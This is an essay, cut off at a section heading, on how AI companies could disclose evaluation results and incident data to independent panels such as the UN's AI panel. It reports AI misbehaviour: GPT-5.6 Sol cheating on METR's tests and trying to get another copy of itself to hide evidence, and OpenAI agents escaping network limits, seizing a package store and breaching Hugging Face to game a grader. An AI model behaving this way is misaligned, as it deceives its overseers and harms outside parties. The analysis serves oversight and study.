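# Disclosure by AI Companies to Independent Scientific Panels: Contents, Terms and Precedents

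## The information gap between AI companies and independent scientists

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They also run most of the evaluations of those models, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Outsiders mostly see the results that the companies decide to publish. Under a proposed remedy called structured disclosure, companies would give specified evidence to independent scientists in a fixed form and on a fixed schedule.

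In its July 2026 Preliminary Report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the problem as information asymmetry, in which one side knows far more than the other. It wrote that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products and that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel acknowledged that the law requires some disclosures. But AI has no standard independent assessment like those for drugs and aircraft, and the Panel judged that without one, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

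According to the same report, leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The developers define these thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them. The report also attributes 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 to private firms, so companies make most decisions about safeguards and release. This makes the information gap matter more, because an outsider who wants to know how close a model came to a threshold has to ask the company that set the threshold, ran the test and sells the model.

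### Who could receive the evidence

The UN Panel is an obvious candidate. The UN General Assembly established it through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must declare their conflicts of interest. The Assembly confined their work to the non-military domain. They write assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", publishing one summary report a year and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.

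The resolution does not give the Panel the power to request information from companies or compel them to provide it. Members may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The only paragraph that names the private sector invites companies, states and foundations to support the Panel through voluntary contributions, and to make them publicly. Companies may therefore give the Panel money, but the resolution does not require them to share data. It also has no rule on how members should handle confidential files that a company offers, and a company could argue that unpublished test records are not "existing research". The Assembly can revisit these terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

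The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), illustrates how the Panel works without the power to compel disclosure. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel analysed material that others had released: the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Afterwards the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged experts from frontier AI companies to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but companies can decline.

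The Panel has some of the independence that a recipient needs. UN officials neither review nor approve its findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It also avoids making policy recommendations. At the July launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, answered that making recommendations is not the Panel's role and would politicise the work, according to the UN transcript. Such a panel could assess a company's evidence, but someone else would have to require the company to provide it.

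The International AI Safety Report is a similar but older project that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. About a hundred experts, again chaired by Bengio, review published research for governments. The UN Panel cites the 2026 edition as its source for the passage on developer goodwill. The Safety Report's experts cannot compel a company to answer either.

Government AI institutes have more access to AI models than independent scientists do. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but this depends on the companies' agreement, which another country's government can block. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving the institute early access, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The European Commission has more secure access because the EU's AI Act lets it demand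 documents from providers of general-purpose models, but it does this as a regulator, not as a scientific institute.

Private evaluators such as METR have only the access their contracts give them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that some existing contracts stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, also depend on terms the two sides negotiate, and either side can withdraw.

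Several groups asked for stronger measures in the autumn of 2026. After 22 countries issued a declaration in September, Guterres noted the call for an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", dpa-AFX reported. In October about 400 scientists proposed an international body with a registry of significant security incidents, which they said should eventually become public. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he also spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. All of these proposals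 are still only requests, and the one for comparable assessments comes closest to structured disclosure, because it would require companies to report the same things in the same form.

### What structured disclosure means

A disclosure counts as structured if it has six parts:

- a recipient, meaning a named body that can ask follow-up questions;
- fields, the items that every company has to fill in, such as the model version, the test, the computing budget and the score;
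- a schedule, with dates or triggers that the company does not control;
- a completeness rule, which settles what the company must include and how it must mark anything it withholds;
- a means of checking, so that the recipient has some chance of catching a false or missing entry;
- a rule on publication, which settles who decides what the public sees, and when.

Much of the benefit of disclosure comes from the completeness rule. Suppose that a company runs 30 tests for dangerous abilities before a launch and accurately describes 18 of them in public. A reader cannot tell whether the other 12 were routine repeats or the worst results of the year, and usually cannot even know that they exist. Under a completeness rule, the company lists all 30 and gives a reason for each one it does not describe, so the recipient at least knows how much has been left out. Checking also matters, because without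 it a company could leave five tests off the list with no risk of being caught. The recipient might, for instance, pick a few entries at random and ask for the original logs.

Disclosure to a panel is separate from publication. A company can tell a panel everything on the list while giving the public only a summary, or nothing for six months. People debating disclosure often conflate the two, but a company may have a good reason to keep something from its rivals without having one to keep it from a panel.

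Other arrangements also move information out of companies, and people sometimes use "transparency" for all of them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Claims and examples | The company |
| System card | A report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model | The company, above any legal minimum |
| Model access | Use of the model itself | The evaluator picks the tests; the company picks the version and the limits |
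| Audit | An opinion on whether the company met a standard | The auditor, within the terms of the contract |
| Inspection | Whatever records a regulator demands | The regulator, by force of law |
| Structured disclosure | A full set of specified records | Rules that apply before anyone knows the results |

An audit is the easiest of these to confuse with disclosure. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 later agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor may read all of a company's files and publish only one page. A customer can use that page to check whether the company followed its own rules, but it does little to help a scientist judge whether the rules were good, because the evidence stays inside the company.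 An inspection does give a regulator evidence, but the regulator has to know what to look for, whereas in a disclosure the company assembles the evidence. Inspection and disclosure work well together because an inspector can start from the disclosed list.

Three ordinary cases test the definition.

The system card a company publishes at launch can be long, candid and useful, but it is only a publication. It has no named recipient with a right to ask questions. The company chooses most of the contents, times the card to its own release plan, and does not list what it left out.

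A confidential incident notice to a state agency comes much closer. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorization. If a law names the agency, prescribes the contents and sets a deadline, the notice counts as structured disclosure on a narrow subject, with confidentiality as its rule on publication. However, the agency learns of the incidents that companies report, and it has little to check those reports against unless it can see internal records. The agency is also not a scientific panel, so independent scientists benefit only if it passes the information on.

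A test account gives an evaluator access to the model but not to the company's records. The evaluator can produce new evidence, which is sometimes more useful than any document, but does not learn what the company's own staff found or whether an earlier version did worse. Some questions cannot be answered this way even in principle. The UN Panel notes that outsiders could check methods that read a closed model's internal activity only if they had deeper access. An evaluator can, however, use the account to rerun a disclosed test and check the reported score.

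### The case for disclosure to a panel

The argument rests on three premises, and each has a serious objection.

The case for disclosure begins with the claim that companies hold evidence that is needed for public decisions and that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. A sceptic can reply that a great deal is already public. The journalist Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN Panel, said at the launch of its Preliminary Report that the Panel wrote it in about a month and a half. The report shows that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Governments can see that capabilities are rising fast without access to confidential files.

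Public scores show the overall trend, but they give much less information about particulars, such as whether a safeguard failed in internal use or how near a model came to a threshold. Much of the public evidence also comes from the companies themselves. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel's capability claims rely heavily on material from developers and those close to them. They also doubt that the Panel has demonstrated its independence. The information gap is clearest for incidents. The breach in the summer of 2026 affected two companies, so both could report on it. Had the agents stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the only witness would have been OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome. The UN Panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which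 is a reason to pool reports even if every company is honest.

The next premise, that independent scientists could do something useful with the evidence, is open to a serious objection. The UN Panel's members include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist as well as computer scientists, a mix better suited to a broad assessment than to reading server logs. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Experts who have read the published accounts still disagree about what they mean. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) say they think the Panel mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a failure of the model. More logs would probably not settle that disagreement. Governments are no better placed because, according to the UN Panel, most countries, including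 many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

But this objection applies mainly to raw data and to panels without staff. A competent statistician can work through a table of every test run, with its settings and score, in a week, and fixed fields exist to produce such tables. The panel would still need a few engineers of its own to spot unusual settings. The UN Panel would have trouble paying for them, because the General Assembly told its Secretariat to find support "within existing resources" and the rest comes from voluntary contributions. As it stands, the Panel could use a well-designed disclosure but would struggle with raw data.

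The last premise is that the value of what disclosure reveals outweighs the harm it causes. Companies worry most openly about trade secrets. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI fear evaluators working inside one company could carry proprietary information to a rival. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Disclosure also carries a security risk, because a precise account of how a model helped with a cyberattack can teach other attackers. Keeping disclosures confidential can address much of both problems.

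Mandatory disclosure cannot reveal the results of a test that nobody ran. A company that has to hand over every bad result has a reason to look less hard for bad results, or to discuss them in person instead of in writing. This is probably the most serious drawback, and it harms the safety work that disclosure is meant to inform. Rules can require certain tests, so that the panel can see when a result is missing. They help much less with exploratory work, where a researcher follows a hunch and finds something that no reporting form covers.

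It is unclear how large these drawbacks would be for AI companies. The UN Panel reviewed the existing instruments for governing AI and found limited evidence that they work in practice, so AI's own record is of little help in estimating the drawbacks. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have had much longer to learn what people stop writing down when others can read their records.

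## What a panel would need to know about evaluations and capability claims

When a company says that a new model cannot help a novice make a weapon, it is giving a capability assessment, which is a judgement about what the model can do in the world, based on evaluations and other evidence. To reach that judgement, its staff chose which danger to test for, which questions to ask, which version of the model to test, which tools it could use, how to mark its answers, whom to compare it with, and how high a score would worry them. Different choices can turn an alarming result into a reassuring one even if every reported number is accurate.

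*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what a company should report about these choices. It is a reporting standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, McCaslin and colleagues settled on 28 criteria: three on the threat, nine on how the test works and who marks it, three on elicitation, three on results, five on comparison with humans and five on interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to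 other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test. No report met the other seven for any test, including giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their marks to the companies for comment. The reports predate STREAM, and the researchers had the impression that reports were getting more detailed over time.

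### From the question to the claim

A disclosure should start by describing who might misuse the model and how the model would help them. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most undergraduate science training, whose main obstacle is laboratory technique. A reader who knows this can see that a quiz on textbook biology tests the wrong thing. Without that description, a reader could mistake a low score on the quiz for evidence of safety.

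The company should also write down in advance what each score would mean. An easy test can rule out a danger, because a model that fails it is very unlikely to manage the real task, but passing is little evidence that the model can do that task. In another of STREAM's samples, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, and one that scores higher needs further tests.

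STREAM's requirements for the task set are the number of questions, how staff chose them if they used only part of a test, and one example with an answer. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell whether these questions test factual knowledge or planning, and so cannot judge how worrying a high score would be. A panel could read all 33 questions to find out.

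Companies often test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and then release a later one. The disclosure has to identify the checkpoint tested, or a weaker model's score can be mistaken for the released model's. It also has to state which safeguards were on during the test. If a model refuses half the questions and the graders mark each refusal as a failure, the low score shows that the refusals work, but an attacker who gets around them may still get correct answers. Testing a version without safeguards helps, though removing them can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, so they recommend testing both versions.

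Elicitation is the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. The same model can do far better with a web browser and five attempts than with one attempt and no tools. A company that reports only the score can therefore present a low result from a weak test as evidence that the model lacks ability. Model cards, the usual template for such reports, do not prevent this. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that they do not prescribe how to link each ability to its benchmark, prompts and scoring.

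*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such details are missing. It examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, checking for the few settings needed to repeat a test, such as the cap on output length. At least one was missing from 96.5% of the results. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published a score. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. These results cover benchmarks of every kind, not just those for dangerous abilities, and the database takes many of them from leaderboards, so it may miss settings that a company described elsewhere. Even so, the developers know these settings and could report them with little effort.

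Scoring covers the format of the answers as well as the marking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI gave o3 a version with one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must select every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that did not show in the easier format. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but readers of the o3 report had no way of knowing that the format mattered.

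Open-ended answers need a grader, and a lenient grader can raise a score as much as a better model can. STREAM therefore calls for reporting who wrote the answer key, whether human graders knew which answers came from a model, and how often the graders agreed. Many companies now use an AI model as the grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders favoured models from their own family, so the disclosure should name the grader and show how closely its marks match experts' marks.

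A panel also needs something to compare a score with. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Such mismatches are common enough that STREAM calls for reporting the experts' number, qualifications, time limit and tools, along with any differences between their test and the model's. Tired or badly paid experts score lower, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

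The number of questions limits how precise a result can be. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. A score of 60% has an interval of 43% to 77% with 33 questions, and 55% to 65% with 400. Running the same 33 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but does not remove the uncertainty from having so few questions, so a panel needs to know both the number of questions and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues also want the best run reported alongside the average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

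The last step in an evaluation is to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. STREAM calls for the company to report which evidence decided the judgement, what results would have changed it, and whether the company registered these criteria beforehand. Companies' own safety frameworks are often too vague to determine whether a threshold has been reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how it would combine the results into an overall judgement. A panel needs a dated copy of the decision rule from before testing so that it can tell whether the company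 changed the rule after seeing the results.

STREAM also asks for a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months. Users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a score just below a threshold may later rise above it.

### When the method changes the result

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results for its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a human would need, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the horizon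 from how often the model succeeds at each length.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests for its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts:

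| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

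METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. A panel reviewing that conclusion would need those scores and a list of every attempt, with its outcome and the reason for any cheating label, so that it could recalculate the horizon under its own rule.

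The choice of harness affected results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for the model with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, the best score was 99.9%. These best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same "high" level, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, an even larger gap.

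OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the game went on. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should match how people use its products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it keeps the standard harness because that treats every company's model the same way.

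Both positions are reasonable, but a score can mislead when it is reported without its harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that people widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and acknowledged that TNW had done so too. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. A panel would want the standard-harness score to track progress over time. To judge danger, it would want the highest score that a determined user could reach.

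### What a final score leaves out

STREAM calls for the number of runs behind a reported figure, which does not include runs the company left out of that figure. Staff have ordinary reasons to abandon or repeat a run, such as a crashed server or a mistake. But someone who repeats a test until the result looks right, and then reports that run, can mislead badly even if each run was conducted honestly. The completeness rule therefore has to cover every run that staff started, as well as every test. The computers that launch the runs can log them automatically, which makes the record harder to alter afterwards.

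A panel would need scores from earlier checkpoints because a model can appear to lose an ability during training. If a checkpoint from March solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the released model solves 30%, the company may have removed the ability or only taught the model to refuse, and the final score would be the same either way. With scores for several checkpoints, the panel would at least see the drop and could ask for a test to determine which had happened.

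Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model used only inside the company may never get one, even though it can write the company's code and run its experiments for months. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI concerns this sort of work, which would begin inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, as Stelling and colleagues note, but these frameworks are plans and contain no test results.

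For internal models, the start of internal use has to trigger disclosure. The panel would need to know when that use began, which tests the company had run by then, how many people and automated agents use the model, what systems it can reach, whether it can act without approval, and who monitors it. Companies train so many experimental models that a list of all of them would be useless. A workable rule might cover any model that beats the company's best public model on an agreed test, or that can change important internal systems unsupervised.

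Models can also recognize that they are being tested, and if a model behaves well for that reason, its results are falsely reassuring. METR was able to see GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment because OpenAI gave METR access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

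METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. But it warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary test before release cannot show whether they have. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether a model recognises that it is being tested, although Reuel and colleagues include this in their reporting framework. A panel should ask how many transcripts contain signs of such recognition, how staff searched for them, and whether the company trained the model on its chain of thought, since that training can teach a model to stop writing down its intentions.

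A single verdict can hide disagreement among the people who reached it. STREAM asks for a summary of any notable disagreement and how the company handled it, or a statement that there was none. It also asks how long the team had to consider the results, because some companies have allowed only days or even hours. The panel does not need the names of those who disagreed. Staff might still hesitate to put their objections in writing if managers draft the summary, so it would be better to let staff write to the panel directly.

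### An invented example

The company, model and numbers in this example are all invented. A company tests whether its new model, Larch 3, can break into computer networks. The system card contains this passage:

> Larch 3 solved 31% of the tasks in our internal network-intrusion evaluation. Professional security testers averaged 58%. We conclude that Larch 3 does not reach our High threshold for cyber capability.

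A panel would need something closer to this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Could the model, working alone, break into the network of a medium-sized company? |
| Rule set before testing | On 2 March, staff wrote down that a score of 50% or more would mean "High". |
| Task set | Staff wrote 40 tasks. On 11 March, after the first run, they dropped 8 because of faults in the simulated network. The model had solved 6 of those 8. |
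| Model version | The checkpoint of 9 March, with training to refuse harmful requests. The company released a checkpoint from 28 March, which nobody tested. |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task, a command line, and a cap of 1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). |
| Scoring | The model succeeds if it fetches a marked file. It failed 22 tasks: in 14 it hit the cap, in 5 it refused, and in 3 it fetched the file but staff disallowed the result because it had found the password in a leftover log. |
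| Human baseline | Six professionals tried the 12 shortest tasks, with 8 hours for each, and averaged 58%. The model also scored 58% on those 12. |
| Result | 10 of 32 tasks, or 31% (95% confidence interval: 18% to 49%). |
| Other runs | 15 March, cap of 5 million tokens: 15 of 32 (47%). 17 March, same cap, version without refusal training: 18 of 32 (56%). 18 March: staff stopped a run after 16 tasks to free up computers, when the model had solved 9. |
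| Signs of test recognition | In 7 of 32 transcripts, the model wrote that the network looked like an exercise. |
| Internal use | Since 24 February, 200 engineers have used an earlier checkpoint that can edit the company's code. Nobody ran this test on it. |
| Judgement and dissent | Below "High". Four assessors agreed. A fifth argued that the run of 17 March had crossed the line. They had three days to decide. |
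| Withheld | Details of two unpatched software flaws that appear in the tasks. A government AI institute holds them. |

Both numbers in the system card are accurate, but they come from different sets of tasks. On the tasks that the professionals tried, the model did as well as they did, and the run of 17 March scored above the company's own threshold. The company's verdict may still be right, because the confidence interval for that run, with only 32 tasks, is 39% to 72%, the eight dropped tasks may have been faulty, and the version without refusal training is not on sale. The panel could inspect the eight tasks and ask the company to test the checkpoint it released, but someone with only the system card would not know to ask about either.

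The company's staff would already have almost everything in the table. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM on the same principle, and they found when writing sample answers that many criteria take only a few sentences to answer.

### Dangerous details and spoiled tests

One objection to releasing this much detail is that it spoils the tests. If questions and answers appear online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat the answers without having the ability being tested, a problem researchers call contamination. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark and still tells readers a good deal.

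The other objection is that details could help attackers. Even a high score can be a hazard, because people with bad intentions can use it to choose which model to try.

STREAM deals with this through redaction and attestation. A company can black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps in an example question, and still show what kind of question it is and how hard it is compared with the rest. If the company has to leave out a detail, it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement for the public report. The company then loses no marks for the omission. Reed and colleagues suggest the same approach for elicitation methods that a company considers commercially valuable.

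An attestation is only as reliable as the evidence the third party saw. A third party could write "We reviewed the elicitation methods and found them adequate" after a month with the raw transcripts or an afternoon with a slide deck. The attestation should list the material the company provided and the questions the third party could not answer.

Both objections are much weaker when the details go only to a panel. A company that writes its own test already has every question, and a second copy on a panel's secured computer puts nothing on the public internet. The copy could still leak if hackers targeted the panel or a member pasted a question into a commercial chatbot that stores what users type. The panel can reduce these risks by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises and limiting the most dangerous details to a few members with the right training.

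Most of the fields in the Larch 3 record would not help an attacker break into a network. These include the number of tasks, the dates of the runs, the checkpoint, the confidence interval and the split among the assessors. The danger lies mainly in the tasks themselves, the model's successful answers and the methods for getting past safeguards, so a company has no security reason to hide how many times it ran the test.

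## What incident data would cover

Evaluations cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Incident records can reveal others, but companies, governments and researchers define an incident differently, so a panel could not simply add up their reports.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorization. In a near miss, something prevents this, as when a firewall stops an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software tools) from reaching the internet. A hazard is a condition, such as hundreds of agents sharing one password, that makes an incident more likely, whether or not one occurs. A misuse report concerns a person who used an AI system to do harm, for example to write malware. Counting misuse separately helps because the remedies differ. A company can close a criminal's account, but if an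 agent broke into a system on its own, the company has to change how it trains or confines the model.

Official definitions depend mainly on harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, an "AI hazard". The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

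California's SB 53 is narrower still. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or altering its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

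On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents in its tests had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. In two of the accounts, the company said, the agents had only read data.

| Definition | Does the case count? |
|---|---|
| Harm, or action outside authorization | Yes, as an incident with no known harm |
| OECD | As a hazard, and as an incident only if reading the files violated someone's rights |
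| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Probably not, unless the agent read personal data and so breached obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Almost certainly not, because the agent injured nobody and did not deceive its developer |

Even the breach of Hugging Face is hard to fit into California's definition, because it injured nobody and the agents mostly tried to deceive the software they thought would grade their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

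Definitions based on harm would also have missed the events that led up to the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. That day, other agents used strangers' leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff found the takeover and shut the store down. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a week agents had broken into Hugging Face.

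OpenAI has not reported any harm to outsiders from the earlier events. A panel could hardly have acted on a report filed on 5 July, but a report on the events of May would have given it about six weeks. The earlier report might also have alerted OpenAI's own managers. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

If companies reported every unauthorized act separately, thousands of reports of minor shortcuts would make the important ones hard to find. Agents often take shortcuts, and OpenAI found that most of the cheating in its training runs consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. A company could instead report individually when an agent enters someone else's system or takes control of one it was only supposed to use, and give monthly totals for everything else.

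### What to record

In July, METR set out questions that an inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour should answer. According to The Decoder, they include which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived people, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

Public sources often lack this information. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents. They could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of these disclosures, and in 390 the sources did not show how the safeguards had performed. The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, but its record still has gaps.

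| Field | What a scientist needs | Public record of the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Every model that took part, and which safeguards were off | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%), both without the filters that block hacking |
| Task | The exact instructions | Hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR summarised the instructions, but OpenAI's report left out the prompt. |
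| Permissions | What the agents could use, and what they were supposed to stay out of | They could install software packages, but had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. |
| Timeline | When the event began, when staff noticed it and when they contained it | Agents broke in between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected them to the breach on 20 July and began containing them that day. |
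| Detection | What raised the alarm, and which earlier alerts staff set aside | A monitoring alert on 19 July, after others on 27 June and 5 July |
| Harm | Who suffered it, who checked, and what remains unknown | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. |
| Cause | The best current explanation, with its date and any disagreement | OpenAI points to impossible tasks, very long runs, and training that had rewarded similar shortcuts. |
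| Correction | What changed, and whether anyone tested the change | OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted network access and expanded its monitoring. |
| Exposure | How many agents ran, and for how long | At least tens of thousands, many of them for several days. OpenAI redacted some of the figures. |

The entry for cause needs a date because explanations change. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honest work. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. A company that relied on the first explanation might have hidden the solutions more carefully, which would not have addressed the agents' main reason for breaking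 in.

A form should distinguish between "none", "none found" and "not checked" when it asks about harm. OpenAI can search its own logs, but it depends on the owners of other systems to find out what an agent did there. The form should also ask for evidence that the correction works. For example, OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and a panel could ask to see the test behind that claim.

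### Why counts need an exposure figure

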